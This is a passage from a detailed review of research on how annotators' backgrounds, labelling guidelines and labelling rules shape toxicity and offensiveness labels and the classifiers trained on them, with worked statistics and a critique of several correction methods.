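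The effect of care survived in both halves of D3CODE, which supports Davani and colleagues' finding that care raises offensiveness ratings. About 40 per cent of the surviving effects were interactions between annotators' traits and particular kinds of words. For instance, women seemed to rate comments with slurs related to prostitution as more offensive. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves, although the two groups of annotators had similar backgrounds and rated the same comments. For example, the effect for Egyptian annotators' reaction to abusive words survived in only one half.

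The two effects that held in all three subsets of the fourth dataset have little to do with background. Annotators gave higher toxicity ratings to comments they wanted removed and lower ratings to comments they were fine with seeing. Their answers about removing or seeing a comment are almost a second rating of it, so it is unsurprising that they predict the toxicity rating. The effects of age, gender and politics on their own did not hold in all three subsets.

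These results don't prove that background has no effect. Maurer and colleagues describe their approach as conservative. The horseshoe prior is designed to remove small effects, so a real difference of a tenth of a point could easily disappear. The subsets of the fourth dataset were also much smaller than the whole, which makes every estimate from them less certain.

The method may not be conservative enough for the interactions, though. The models give each annotator a personal level of strictness, but not a personal sensitivity to hateful words. If one older annotator reacts strongly to such words, all 50 of that person's ratings again count as separate evidence about older people. The researchers considered adding personal sensitivities but found the calculation infeasible. One surviving interaction was clearly an accident of sampling. Hindu annotators in Measuring Hate Speech seemed to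 react differently to slang and misspellings because they had happened to receive more comments containing them, and they tended to rate those comments as not hateful.

### Why a small share can still matter

A trait that explains 3 per cent of the variance may sound negligible, but a few invented numbers show why it need not be. If a proportion *p* of annotators belongs to a group whose ratings are *d* points higher than everyone else's, the group explains

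p × (1 − p) × d² / (variance of all ratings)

Suppose ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, and so a variance of 1.44. If two equally large groups differ by 0.4 points on average, group membership explains only 2.8 per cent of that variance. But if the project labels every comment with an average rating of 3 or more as harmful, a comment that one group rates 3.2 on average and the other 2.8 will be labelled harmful if the first group rates it and not harmful if the second does.

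A small group can explain very little of the total variance in ratings. In one sample of 5,002 annotators, described below, 23 identified as non-binary. If they rated every comment a full point higher than everyone else, the difference would explain only 0.3 per cent of the variance. A moderation system could still get their judgements badly wrong.

Averages also hide differences that affect only a few comments. If two equally large groups give the same average ratings to 95 per cent of comments but differ by two points on the other 5 per cent, perhaps those that contain a slur against one of the groups, the average gap across all comments is a tenth of a point, and group membership explains less than 0.2 per cent of the variance.

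For this reason, a project shouldn't use the overall share that background explains to decide whose labels it can do without. Maurer and colleagues recommend using many annotators from the affected groups for comments that are likely to divide people, such as those with slurs against women, and fewer for the rest. The interactions they found suggest this approach.

### Group averages and individual people

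Even a real difference between groups may reveal little about any one annotator. The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that individuals behave like the average of their group. Suppose 55 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men would call a certain comment toxic. With a few thousand annotators, this difference would be highly statistically significant. But someone who guessed "toxic" for every woman and "not toxic" for every man would be right only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin.

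Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether knowing an annotator's group helps to predict that person's labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people in the United States. They started with a classifier that had a shared language model and a separate final layer for each annotator, which learns that person's habits from about 22 labels. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. For comparison, they also trained classifiers after randomly shuffling annotators between groups.

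The group layers did not significantly improve predictions. For women's labels, the average F1 was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones. For men's labels, the figures were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6.

This is a demanding test, because the classifier already had examples of each person's own labels. A group average could still be a useful first guess for someone whose labels the classifier hasn't seen. The researchers also looked at one trait at a time and at toxicity in general, and they expect groups to matter more for comments about those groups.

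In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed the first two limitations. They trained a language model, Llama 3, on labels from 2,614 annotators for five tasks, including POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings. The model received the text alone, with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, with a number identifying the annotator, or with both the traits and the number. The traits improved predictions somewhat, and the number improved them much more. Supplying both was no better than supplying the number alone.

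The traits gave almost no benefit for annotators whose labels the model had never seen. Orlikowski and colleagues compared people with common and unique combinations of traits, and found that the model had learned to recognise individuals rather than how groups such as Hispanic women or graduates tend to label. Most of the gain came from people with a unique combination. For example, if a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as reliably as an ID number would. There was no consistent improvement for people who shared their combination with many others.

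Other researchers have found demographic traits more useful. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) found that demographic information about annotators significantly improved predictions of when they would disagree. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) found that demographic traits improved predictions of individual ratings, while annotators' ID numbers made them worse. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and suggest that the datasets or model design might explain it.

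### What predicts an individual better

A person's earlier judgements predict their labels better than their demographic group does. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, trained a model to learn a numerical profile of each annotator from that person's labels. On four datasets with more than 50 annotators each, this raised accuracy by about 4 to 17 percentage points. The largest gain was in rating the sentiment of tweets, where one model improved from 47 to 65 per cent. For new annotators, who had no earlier labels to learn from, the same model was less accurate with profiles (38 per cent) than without them (44 per cent).

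People's own words can serve a similar purpose. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, studied verdicts from the Reddit forum about personal conflicts that Nguyen and colleagues also used. They had 212,000 verdicts from 13,000 users, along with 3.6 million other comments that these users had written on the forum. A classifier predicted each user's verdict on a new conflict from the description and a selection of the user's comments:

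| Information about the user | Accuracy (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 56.0 |
| All of the user's comments | 65.9 | 55.9 |
| Five random comments | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| Up to five comments that reveal demographics | 67.4 | 58.6 |
| Up to five comments that reveal attitudes | 66.1 | 57.4 |
| The five comments most similar to the new conflict | 71.4 | 62.6 |

About 70 per cent of all verdicts are "not in the wrong", so always giving that answer would match or beat the accuracy in every row except the last. F1, averaged here over both verdicts, is more informative, because the same strategy would score only about 41.

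Demographics worked best among the types of personal information, but the category was broad. It included identity statements, such as being an omnivore who cooks vegan food, which the classifier used more often than statements of age or gender. Three quarters of the most similar comments did not fit any of the researchers' four categories. Many of these were probably the user's opinions on similar conflicts. If so, a person's opinion on one wedding dispute predicts their opinion on another better than their age or occupation does.

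This suggests that which individuals write the labelling rules matters more than demographic quotas. A project could ask candidates to judge a few dozen contested comments and then choose authors whose judgements differ.

### Four guidelines for the same sentences

The instructions can determine whether groups differ at all. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) had 1,013 people in the United States label 600 sentences about cloning and the minimum wage. The task was to identify arguments, which is less emotional than judging offensiveness but still leaves room for opinion. One difficult sentence was a prediction that conservatives will call a higher minimum wage a job killer. Annotators could read this as an argument against the minimum wage or as a report of what other people think.

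The participants belonged to four groups: liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Each person followed one of four guidelines, adapted from earlier research, and labelled about ten sentences. One member of each group labelled every sentence under each guideline, which gave 16 labels per sentence. The researchers then tested whether the groups used the labels equally often:

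| What to mark | Politics | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opinionated claims, whatever their stance on the topic | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| 2. Claims that clearly support or oppose something about the topic | p ≤ 0.01 | p ≤ 0.01 | Not significant |
| 3. Claims backed by evidence or reasoning | p ≤ 0.0001 | p ≤ 0.01 | p ≤ 0.01 |
| 4. Evidence that clearly supports or opposes something about the topic | p ≤ 0.001 | p ≤ 0.001 | p ≤ 0.0001 |

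Under guidelines 2 to 4, conservative men marked more sentences as arguments than the other groups did, and they differed most from liberal women. Instructions matter, as the task-design view holds, but stricter requirements did not bring the groups closer together. Labels differed by politics, gender and age under guidelines 3 and 4, which set the strictest requirements. This may be because annotators have to decide what counts as good evidence, and people tend to find evidence for their own side more convincing.

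Under the first guideline, the groups marked a similar number of sentences, but agreement on which sentences to mark was low. Similar totals can hide a lot of disagreement, as they did in Wiegand and colleagues' study.

The significance tests also treat each person's ten labels as independent. If those labels had a correlation of 0.2, the standard errors should be about 1.7 times larger. That would cast doubt on the results with p-values near 0.01, but the political difference under guideline 3 would probably remain significant. The researchers also did not test directly whether the gaps differed in size between guidelines. The gaps under guidelines 1 and 2 could be fairly similar in size even though only the result under guideline 2 was significant.

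### Recalling personal experience before labelling

Most projects treat an annotator's background as a fixed fact to record on a form. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked whether having their own experience in mind affects how annotators label. They recruited 104 people in Canada and the United States, who each rated ten of 30 posts about immigration, religion or gender from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). The researchers created the posts for the study to be ambiguous, with no slurs or threats.

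Before labelling, 60 participants read about a related dispute, such as a town hall meeting on housing for migrants. An AI interviewer then asked them up to five questions about their connection to the subject. It used their answers to write a short first-person account, which they could reread as they labelled. The other 44 participants skipped these steps.

The average harm rating was 3.12 with the interview and 2.78 without it. Munir and colleagues tested this difference in two ways. Treating all 1,040 ratings as independent gives a p-value of 0.00004, while comparing one average per person gives 0.029. They rightly rely on the second figure, since repeated ratings by the same person are not independent. The difference is still significant, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

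Agreement between annotators fell from an already very low alpha of 0.111 to 0.066. Posts about religion received much higher ratings after the interview (an average of 3.33, up from 2.53). For posts about gender, the average hardly changed but the ratings became more spread out, which suggests that remembering their own experiences led some people to give higher ratings and others lower ones.

The interview group knew that the study was about personal experience, and some participants may have given higher ratings because they thought the researchers wanted them to notice harm. Munir and colleagues argue that this would have made the ratings more alike. But if only some participants raised their ratings for this reason, the average would rise and agreement would fall, which is what happened. The control group also had no conversation about another subject, so the effect could come from reading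 about the dispute or thinking longer about the topic rather than from personal memories.

The groups were also slightly unbalanced, since 60 per cent of the interviewed participants rated the immigration posts, compared with 45 per cent of the others. This imbalance can't explain the whole difference, because 25 of the 30 posts received higher ratings after the interview. The researchers expect a smaller effect on ordinary posts, which are less ambiguous.

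Half of the participants had relevant experience of a kind that a recruitment form can record, such as having migrated or belonging to a minority religion. They found the posts more relevant to their own lives than the other half did, but the two groups' harm ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.61). The interview changed the ratings of people without such experience at least as much as those of people with it (0.40 points compared with 0.28). In their written explanations, people without such experience often drew on something the form did not cover. Some who rated posts about gender, for example, referred to their social class or the region where they grew up.

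## How the skew reaches trained models and what corrects it

A difference between groups of annotators matters in practice only if it affects the trained classifier, because the classifier's output determines what happens to new comments. Classifiers trained on different groups' labels behave differently, but training on a group's own labels doesn't reliably produce the classifier that best predicts that group's labels. Researchers have proposed several ways to correct the skew, but they tested most of them on skew from annotators and only one on skew from labelling rules.

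### From labels to classifiers

Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, studied both people's judgements and the models trained on them. They showed 1,000 participants in the United States 20 pairs of comments each. Each pair consisted of two versions of a comment that mentioned different groups, such as "What town do you live in and how many Muslims live there?" and the same question about Lutherans. Participants said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one but not the other, then guessed how the average American would answer. The researchers chose the study's 1,500 pairs mainly because earlier annotators had disagreed about them.

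The table gives odds ratios for accepting that a moderator may treat the two comments differently. A ratio below 1 means the group accepted this less often than the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Own opinion | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Non-white | 0.94 (not significant) | 0.91 |
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Republican | Democrat | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.13 |
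| Independent | Democrat | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| High school | Bachelor's degree or higher | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| No high school | Bachelor's degree or higher | 0.56 | 0.46 |

On Mechanical Turk, about 44 per cent of answers accepted different treatment. If the share among graduates were the same, an odds ratio of 0.79 would put it at about 38 per cent among people with only a high-school education. The row for people who didn't finish high school is based on about seven participants. By these figures, older participants were also more likely than younger ones to want equal treatment, although Lerner and colleagues say the opposite in their text.

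Like several of the analyses above, the regression treats each person's 20 answers as independent. If we assume a correlation of 0.2 between those answers, a rough correction would leave the gap between high school and college significant, but not the racial gap in guesses about the average American.

Lerner and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on each group's answers. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a classifier's accuracy on each of the two possible answers. Guessing scores 50 per cent. With the contested pairs alone, the classifiers barely beat guessing, so they added pairs from an older dataset that were less contested. For most of those pairs, the dataset had only annotators' guesses about how the average American would answer, and it didn't record the annotators' education. The classifiers therefore predict what annotators think other people would say,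 and they can't show whether the education gap reaches a model.

These are the results for race, in per cent:

| Classifier trained on | Tested on non-white annotators | Tested on white annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white annotators | 55.6 | 58.1 |
| White annotators | 58.4 | 66.5 |
| Everyone | 57.4 | 64.5 |

The classifier trained on white annotators' answers predicted non-white annotators' answers better than the classifier trained on non-white annotators' own answers. Al Kuwatly and colleagues found the same pattern with education. The amount of data may explain the race result, since two thirds of the annotators were white. Politics made little difference. The classifiers trained on Democrats, independents and Republicans scored within two points of one another on each group's answers. This is not very surprising, because all the annotators were trying to describe the same American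 public.

The skew reaches trained models in some form. On a shared test set, classifiers trained on labels from annotators of different genders, races and age groups differed significantly in accuracy. However, as with education, the significance test compares 20 retrainings on labels from largely the same people. The classifier trained on all annotators' labels was also less accurate for combinations of traits that few annotators had.

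### One vote for each group

To give small groups more influence, Lerner and colleagues passed each pair of comments to all the group classifiers and took a majority vote. In this *ensemble*, the classifier trained on non-white annotators has the same vote as the one trained on white annotators, however many people supplied the answers. The researchers compared it with the single classifier that gives every annotation equal weight:

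| Annotators whose answers it predicts | Single classifier | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| White | 63.0 | 68.4 |
| Non-white | 56.5 | 60.5 |
| Aged 38 or over | 61.3 | 66.0 |
| Under 38 | 55.8 | 55.6 |
| Democrats | 57.7 | 61.4 |
| Independents | 66.0 | 70.6 |
| Republicans | 61.7 | 63.1 |

The ensemble was significantly better for eight of nine broad groups, including men and women, and for nine of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and party. It was not significantly worse for any of the others.

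However, a fairer balance doesn't seem to explain the gains. White annotators already dominated the training data, yet they gained more than non-white annotators, so the gap between them grew from 6.5 to 7.9 points. The gap between the age groups nearly doubled. A vote among several classifiers usually beats a single one, because some of their random errors cancel out. To find out how much demographics contributed, researchers would need to compare this ensemble with one trained on random groups of annotators, like the shuffled groups Orlikowski and colleagues used.

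The method also needs enough people in each group. For non-white Republican women aged 38 or over, balanced accuracy rose from 44.7 to 54.8 per cent, but that group had only five annotators. The researchers left non-binary people out of the gender analyses because only 12 took part in the new survey.

### Rules that work for only one group

Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019), in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*, called for methods that detect biased sources in weak supervision and combine their votes fairly. Shin, Cromp and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision*, provided a theorem and a correction method. The method deals with groups in the data, such as comments that mention Black people and comments that don't, and does not use information about who wrote the labelling rules.

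The theorem starts from the idea that a rule works best on one kind of example and worse on examples that differ from it. If both labels are equally common, the accuracy in Shin and colleagues' model is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2θ / (1 + d)))

where θ is the strength of the rule and *d* is the distance between an example and the kind on which the rule works best. For a rule with θ = 2, accuracy is 98 per cent at a distance of 0, 88 per cent at 1, 73 per cent at 3 and 55 per cent at 19.

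If one group's examples lie close to the rule's best point while the other group's lie further and further away, then by the theorem, accuracy on the distant group falls towards 50 per cent, no better than a coin flip. The true labels haven't changed, so a classifier trained on them could still treat both groups equally well. Labelling functions can therefore be "arbitrarily unfair" even on fair data. Shin and colleagues give the example of a bank whose rule relies on credit scores. It may work well for people born in the country and badly for immigrants, who have had less time to build up a credit history.

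The result depends on accuracy declining with distance. The researchers found such a decline in census data, where one rule was right in 90 to 100 per cent of cases in one age group but only 60 to 70 per cent in the other. Accuracy in the model never drops below 50 per cent, so the model can't represent a rule that is usually wrong about a group. A rule that lists a reclaimed slur could easily be right less than half the time on comments by the people who reclaimed it.

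The correction has four steps:

1. Estimate each rule's accuracy separately on the two groups of comments, using the triplet formula.
2. If the two estimates differ by more than a set threshold, find the group on which the rule does worse.
3. Represent every comment as a list of numbers, and shift the worse-served group's comments so that, as a whole, they resemble the other group's. *Optimal transport* finds the way to do this with the least total movement. Each shifted comment then takes the vote that the rule gave to its nearest neighbour in the better-served group.
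4. Pass the revised votes to an ordinary label model.

Shin and colleagues measured two kinds of unfairness. The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between groups in the share of comments that the classifier flags. The *equal opportunity gap* is the difference between groups in the share of toxic comments that it flags. The corrected rows below use the version of the method with the smallest gaps.

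| Dataset | Training labels | Accuracy | F1 | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Rules | 0.854 | 0.223 | 0.560 | 0.546 |
| CivilComments | Corrected rules | 0.882 | 0.047 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| CivilComments | Human labels | 0.893 | 0.251 | 0.083 | 0.091 |
| HateXplain | Rules | 0.584 | 0.590 | 0.170 | 0.133 |
| HateXplain | Corrected rules | 0.612 | 0.687 | 0.072 | 0.037 |
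| HateXplain | Human labels | 0.698 | 0.755 | 0.238 | 0.121 |

The improvement on CivilComments is largely illusory because the corrected classifier flags almost nothing, which leaves almost no gap between groups. About one in ten comments in this dataset is toxic, so the accuracy and F1 figures imply that the classifier caught about 21 per cent of toxic comments before the correction and about 3 per cent after it. Shin and colleagues attribute the fall in F1 to the rarity of toxic comments.

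The correction worked better on HateXplain, where F1 rose and both gaps shrank. A standard alternative is to use a different threshold for flagging each group's posts. On its own, this cut the parity gap to 0.005 but reduced F1 to 0.515. Together with the correction, it cut the gap to 0.002 with an F1 of 0.694. The keyword rules did little better than chance on this dataset, so the researchers added five ready-made toxicity classifiers as sources. The results are therefore weak evidence about rules that people write by hand. A smaller parity gap also isn't always fairer. Even the classifier trained on human labels had a gap of 0.238, which may partly reflect a real difference in how often the two groups of posts are hateful.

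The paper's main results, a 32 per cent improvement in accuracy and an 82.5 per cent reduction in the parity gap, come from predicting whether a bank's customers will open a deposit account, a task that has right answers. The correction can also make results worse. On the census data, one version increased the parity gap from 0.475 to 0.893 and reduced accuracy from 0.717 to 0.560, probably because distances mean little when most features are yes-or-no categories.

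### Where the rule author comes in

The large gap on CivilComments comes from one rule, which votes "toxic" whenever a comment contains a word from a list about race. The list includes "black", "african", "american" and "chinese" alongside "racist" and "nazi". On its own, the rule had a parity gap of 0.634, while none of the other six rules exceeded 0.055. Whoever wrote it treated any mention of race as a sign of toxicity, so it flagged comments that mention Black people far more often than others. The author's decision clearly skewed a trained model, although nobody has linked that decision to the author's background. Rewriting the list would take less work than applying optimal transport and would leave the rule's other votes intact.

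The correction works poorly for differences between authors. It estimates each rule's accuracy from its agreement with other rules, so the majority of authors still set the standard within each group of comments. In the earlier example with three authors from group A and one from group B, suppose the B author's rule labels comments about group B correctly, while the other three rules mislabel them. The B rule would then appear inaccurate on those comments, and the correction could replace its votes there with votes copied from other comments.

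The method also assumes that a comment about one group should get the same label as a similar comment about another. Lerner and colleagues asked people about this assumption, and the answers differed with education, age and politics, so anyone who applies the correction is taking a side in that disagreement.

### Estimating a group's bias

Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, did model the people who supply the labels. They used three sets of labels for Wikipedia comments, including the personal-attack labels that Al Kuwatly and colleagues studied. They also report how often each group flags comments, a figure missing from the earlier study. The table gives the percentages:

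| Label | Below bachelor's degree | Bachelor's degree or higher | Non-native speakers | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attack | 17.6 | 15.8 | 14.4 | 20.0 |
| Aggression | 20.3 | 17.6 | 16.1 | 23.2 |
| Toxicity | 15.2 | 12.6 | 11.8 | 16.9 |

Less educated annotators flagged more comments, which supports the explanation that classifiers trained on their labels were more sensitive because these annotators had a lower threshold for flagging. The two studies divide education at different levels, so the comparison is approximate. Liu and colleagues then estimated each annotator's sensitivity and specificity and analysed the four traits together. Age had significant effects on all three tasks and language on most measures, but education had no significant effect. Some of the education gap may therefore come from differences in age or command of English.

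The GroupAnno method assumes that each comment has one true label. It starts with the share of annotators who flagged the comment, then alternates between two steps. The first uses current estimates of the annotators' sensitivity and specificity to calculate how likely each comment is to be toxic. The second updates those estimates and retrains a text classifier to fit the probabilities.

For example, suppose the text alone gives a comment a 50 per cent chance of being an attack. A strict annotator (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.8) flags it, and a lenient one (sensitivity 0.6, specificity 0.95) does not. The probability of these two votes is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if the comment is an attack and 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 if it isn't. The chance that it is an attack is then 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.19), or about 65 per cent, whereas a majority vote would be tied.

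Background enters through the starting assumption about each annotator:

expected sensitivity = overall average + effects of the person's groups + personal difference

Specificity has an equation of the same form. An annotator's estimate is close to that of their groups when they have given only a few labels, and is based mainly on their own record once they have given thousands. This helps with new annotators, but the method initially treats each of them as a typical member of their groups.

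Modelling annotators' groups added little to modelling them as individuals. On the aggression labels, F1 was 0.513 with a majority vote, 0.851 with a similar method that models only individuals, and 0.862 with GroupAnno. On the other two Wikipedia tasks, adding groups raised F1 by 0.003. Liu and colleagues also tested the method on meeting transcripts that five people had labelled, but that is too few people to distinguish a group's effect from one member's habits.

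GroupAnno follows the competence view by counting any difference from the estimated truth as error. As with a label model, the group that supplies most of the labels largely defines that truth. GroupAnno also gives each group a single sensitivity and specificity for all comments, so it can't represent conservatives who are lenient about racist posts and strict about swearing. Liu and colleagues applied it only to annotators. To use it on labelling functions, a project would need to record the background of each function's author and recruit several authors from each group.

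### A layer for each annotator

A model can also learn each annotator's judgements separately, without anyone first deciding which are correct. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) does this with the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which 23 trained annotators labelled. For each moral foundation, the model predicts whether a given annotator will see a virtue (such as loyalty), a vice (such as betrayal) or neither in a tweet.

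Like the classifier that Orlikowski and colleagues started with, the model combines a shared language model with a separate final layer for each annotator. In the simpler version, this layer adds an offset to the tweet's score for each of the three answers. Suppose a tweet scores 1.0 for "neither" and 0.6 for "betrayal". If an annotator has an offset of 0.8 for "betrayal" and none for "neither", the "betrayal" score rises to 1.4 and the model predicts "betrayal". The fuller version gives each annotator separate weights on 256 features of the text, so it can learn that someone reacts strongly to particular kinds of content.

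The first three columns of figures below show F1 averaged over all three answers. The last column shows how many points the fuller version added to F1 on the virtue and vice labels alone.

| Foundation | Same prediction for everyone | Personal offsets | Personal weights | Gain on virtue and vice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 19.9 |
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 19.3 |
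| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 11.4 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 10.4 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 6.8 |

Offsets raised F1 by an average of 4.2 points across the five foundations, and personal weights raised it by 10.2. Differences in how readily people use a label therefore account for less than half of the gain from personal weights. The annotators' offsets also varied by foundation. Two annotators tended to see harm rather than care in tweets, but on fairness one often chose "neither" and the other rarely did.

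Ren and colleagues connect the larger gains for authority and purity with findings in moral psychology that people across the political spectrum endorse care and fairness, while fewer endorse authority, loyalty and purity. The annotators also agreed less about those three. But the gain for loyalty was barely larger than the gain for care, and purity labels are less than half as common as care labels, which makes them harder to predict without information about the annotator. Because some annotators worked on different topics and never labelled the same tweets, an annotator's identity may give the model information about the topic as well as the person's outlook.

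The method needs many labels from each annotator. These annotators averaged about 5,600 each, while crowd workers often supply a few dozen. The method also can't predict a new annotator's judgements. Ren and colleagues had no access to the annotators' politics or demographics, so they couldn't check whether people with similar offsets had similar backgrounds.

The approach is perspectivist, and its main difficulty is producing a single label. When Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators, the version with offsets matched the aggregated labels about as well as an ordinary classifier, but the version with personal weights did substantially worse. They suggest that averaging requires the model to predict annotators' reactions to topics they never labelled. A moderation system has to keep or remove each comment, so it needs a single decision even if, as a perspectivist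 could object, aggregated labels are the wrong standard.

Ren and colleagues worked only with hand labels. A personal layer for a rule author would have little to learn from except the author's word lists, because the votes contain no other information about the author's judgement.

### Clusters instead of demographic groups

*Beyond Majority Voting* groups annotators by how often they agree, which requires no demographic data, only an anonymous number for each annotator. The software measures each pair's agreement with kappa, using the items both labelled, and usually forms three clusters. Each cluster labels an item by majority vote, with an extra annotator to break ties. A model learns to predict each cluster's labels, and a majority vote of the clusters gives the final answer.

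Grouping annotators into clusters helps when some of them contribute very few labels. Eleven people labelled the sentiment of tweets in Nigerian Pidgin, each contributing between 676 and 7,982 labels. A model trained on 676 labels would perform poorly, but the smallest of the three clusters had 1,266.

The experiments covered 40 datasets in 18 languages. In 25 of the datasets, each annotator formed a separate cluster, so clustering had no effect. In the other 15, a vote among models trained on each cluster beat a classifier trained on majority labels 11 times, and beat a vote among models trained on individual annotators 11 times.

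Some of the improvements come from weak baselines. On the Pidgin tweets, the average F1 over the three labels rose from 23.5 with majority labels to 51.4 with clusters. But 55 per cent of those tweets are negative, so a classifier that called every tweet negative would score about 23.7. The majority-label classifier had probably learned almost nothing. The baselines for Mozambican Portuguese sentiment and English hate speech also match the score from always predicting the most common label, so the three largest gains all start from weak baselines. Clusters improved the score on eight of the other 12 datasets, and the median change was about 4 points.

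Annotators who share a misunderstanding will cluster together just like annotators who share a moral outlook, so someone still has to inspect what the annotators in each cluster believe. The experiments also scored the final vote against majority labels, so they tested whether clusters help predict the majority. They did not test whether a minority's view affects the result, and with three clusters, two can still outvote the third every time.

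The experiments used only annotators, and the method would be hard to apply to labelling rules. Many keyword rules either vote "harmful" or abstain. Two such rules never disagree on a comment they both label, so their chance agreement is 1 and the kappa formula divides zero by zero. Rule authors who disagree about swearing would mostly show it by listing different words. A project could count abstentions as votes, but then two rules would seem to disagree whenever they targeted different kinds of insult.

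### Whose output becomes the label

The corrections make different assumptions and reach their final answers in different ways:

| Correction | Information it needs | View it assumes | Tested on | How it produces one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per demographic group | Annotators' demographics | Perspectivist | Annotators | Majority vote of the group classifiers |
| Copying votes between groups of comments | The group each comment belongs to | Competence | Labelling rules | Ordinary label model |
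| Estimating group bias | Annotators' demographics | Competence | Annotators | Estimate of the true label |
| Annotator layers | Many labels from each person | Perspectivist | Annotators | Average over all annotators |
| Clustering by agreement | Annotator numbers and shared items | Perspectivist, until the final vote | Annotators | Majority vote of the clusters |

The last step can change the label even if every prediction before it is correct. Suppose group A makes up 80 per cent of the population and group B 20 per cent, and 40 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B consider a comment harmful. Equal weights give an average of 60 per cent and the label "harmful". Weights that match the population give 48 per cent and the label "harmless". If the comment is about group B, a project might decide to follow that group's judgement alone. Equal weights are no more neutral than the other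 options, since they give each member of group B four times as much influence as a member of group A.

None of these corrections changes the question that annotators answer, which is where someone who holds the task-design view would look first. In Lerner and colleagues' survey, 8.5 per cent of participants said that every pair of comments should be treated alike, and many of them explained that they opposed moderation altogether. Someone who wanted a moderator to delete both comments would have chosen the same option, so all the methods above would count that person as agreeing with the opponents of moderation. Telling them apart would require another question on the form.

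## What changes when a language model applies or writes the rules

A keyword rule can't distinguish "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter" from an insult that contains the same word. A rule author can now write the distinction in plain English and have a language model apply it to every comment, for example "Mark insults aimed at a person or group as harmful, but ignore swearing that isn't aimed at anyone". Like a labelling function, this instruction lets one person set a standard that a machine applies at scale. But the labels also depend on the model's training, which affects what it counts as an insult.

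### Prompts and rubrics as labelling rules

*Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) presents a spreadsheet tool that assembles a labelling prompt from three parts. The context describes the purpose of the labelling and where the texts come from, the rule book defines each label, and the examples show texts with the labels the prompt's author considers right. The author's background can affect all three. Someone who gives "2nd wave about to be a bitch" as an example of a harmless tweet is taking a position on swearing, as is someone who lists "bitch" in a keyword rule.

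A *rubric* splits the standard into separate criteria, usually with weights. Suppose an author gives a comment 3 points if it insults a group, 1 point if it contains a slur, and −3 points if it quotes the insult in order to criticise it. Comments with 2 or more points are labelled harmful. A comment that quotes a racist slur to condemn it meets all three criteria and scores 1, so it is labelled harmless. If another author sets the last weight at −1, the same comment scores 3 and is labelled harmful, even though both authors listed the same criteria and the model judged each criterion identically.

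A project could use a label model to combine the labels from several authors' prompts, as it would with keyword rules. But if all the prompts run on the same language model, their labels will share its mistakes. A label model that assumes independent errors would treat the resulting agreement as a sign of accuracy.

### Refining a prompt without known answers

People usually improve a labelling prompt by reading some of the model's labels, changing the wording and trying again. To test how well this works, He and colleagues asked 20 people to write prompts that would get GPT-4o to sort tweets about COVID into five levels of sentiment as they would themselves. In each round, participants saw labels for either 10 or 50 tweets and then revised their prompts. At the end, each participant labelled 50 tweets by hand, and the researchers scored all of that person's prompts against those labels.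 Unlike in Snorkel's user study, disagreeing with other people didn't lower a participant's scores.

After four revisions, nine people's prompts matched their own labels better than their first prompts had, ten people's matched them worse, and one person's matched them equally well. Many of the individual changes could be luck. If a revision affects whether the model is right on ten of the 50 tweets, chance alone will typically move accuracy by about six points up or down. The average over all 20 people is more reliable, and it rose only slightly, from 54.2 to 55.3 per cent.

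The participants were a postdoctoral researcher, nine doctoral students, nine master's students and an undergraduate, recruited through the researchers' networks, social media and university mailing lists. All had used language models before, but only five had used them to label data. The study did not compare results by education or any other part of the participants' background, and the group was too uniform for such a comparison to reveal much. The study does show that well-educated people who use language models regularly can revise a prompt several times without improving it.

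Participants also disagreed about how to label the tweets. The average kappa between two participants' hand labels was 0.25, so a prompt that perfectly reproduced one participant's judgement would still have produced many labels that another considered wrong.

Participants who could read the model's explanations for its labels agreed more with one another when labelling by hand (a kappa of 0.33) than participants who did not see explanations (0.19). He and colleagues suggest that the explanations led people to adopt the model's standard, although the exercise was meant to teach the model theirs. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers moved two people who had switched the explanations off into the group without explanations.

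Another result also suggests that the explanations may have moved people's judgements closer to the model's. The first prompts of people who later saw explanations were 59 per cent accurate, compared with 51 per cent for the others. The researchers attribute this difference to chance, since participants wrote their first prompts before seeing any explanations. But the hand labels used for scoring came at the end of the session, so a shift in judgement would have raised the scores of even the first prompts.

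He et al. recommend starting with at least a small set of hand-labelled examples. These would let authors measure progress and would record their judgement before the model could influence it.

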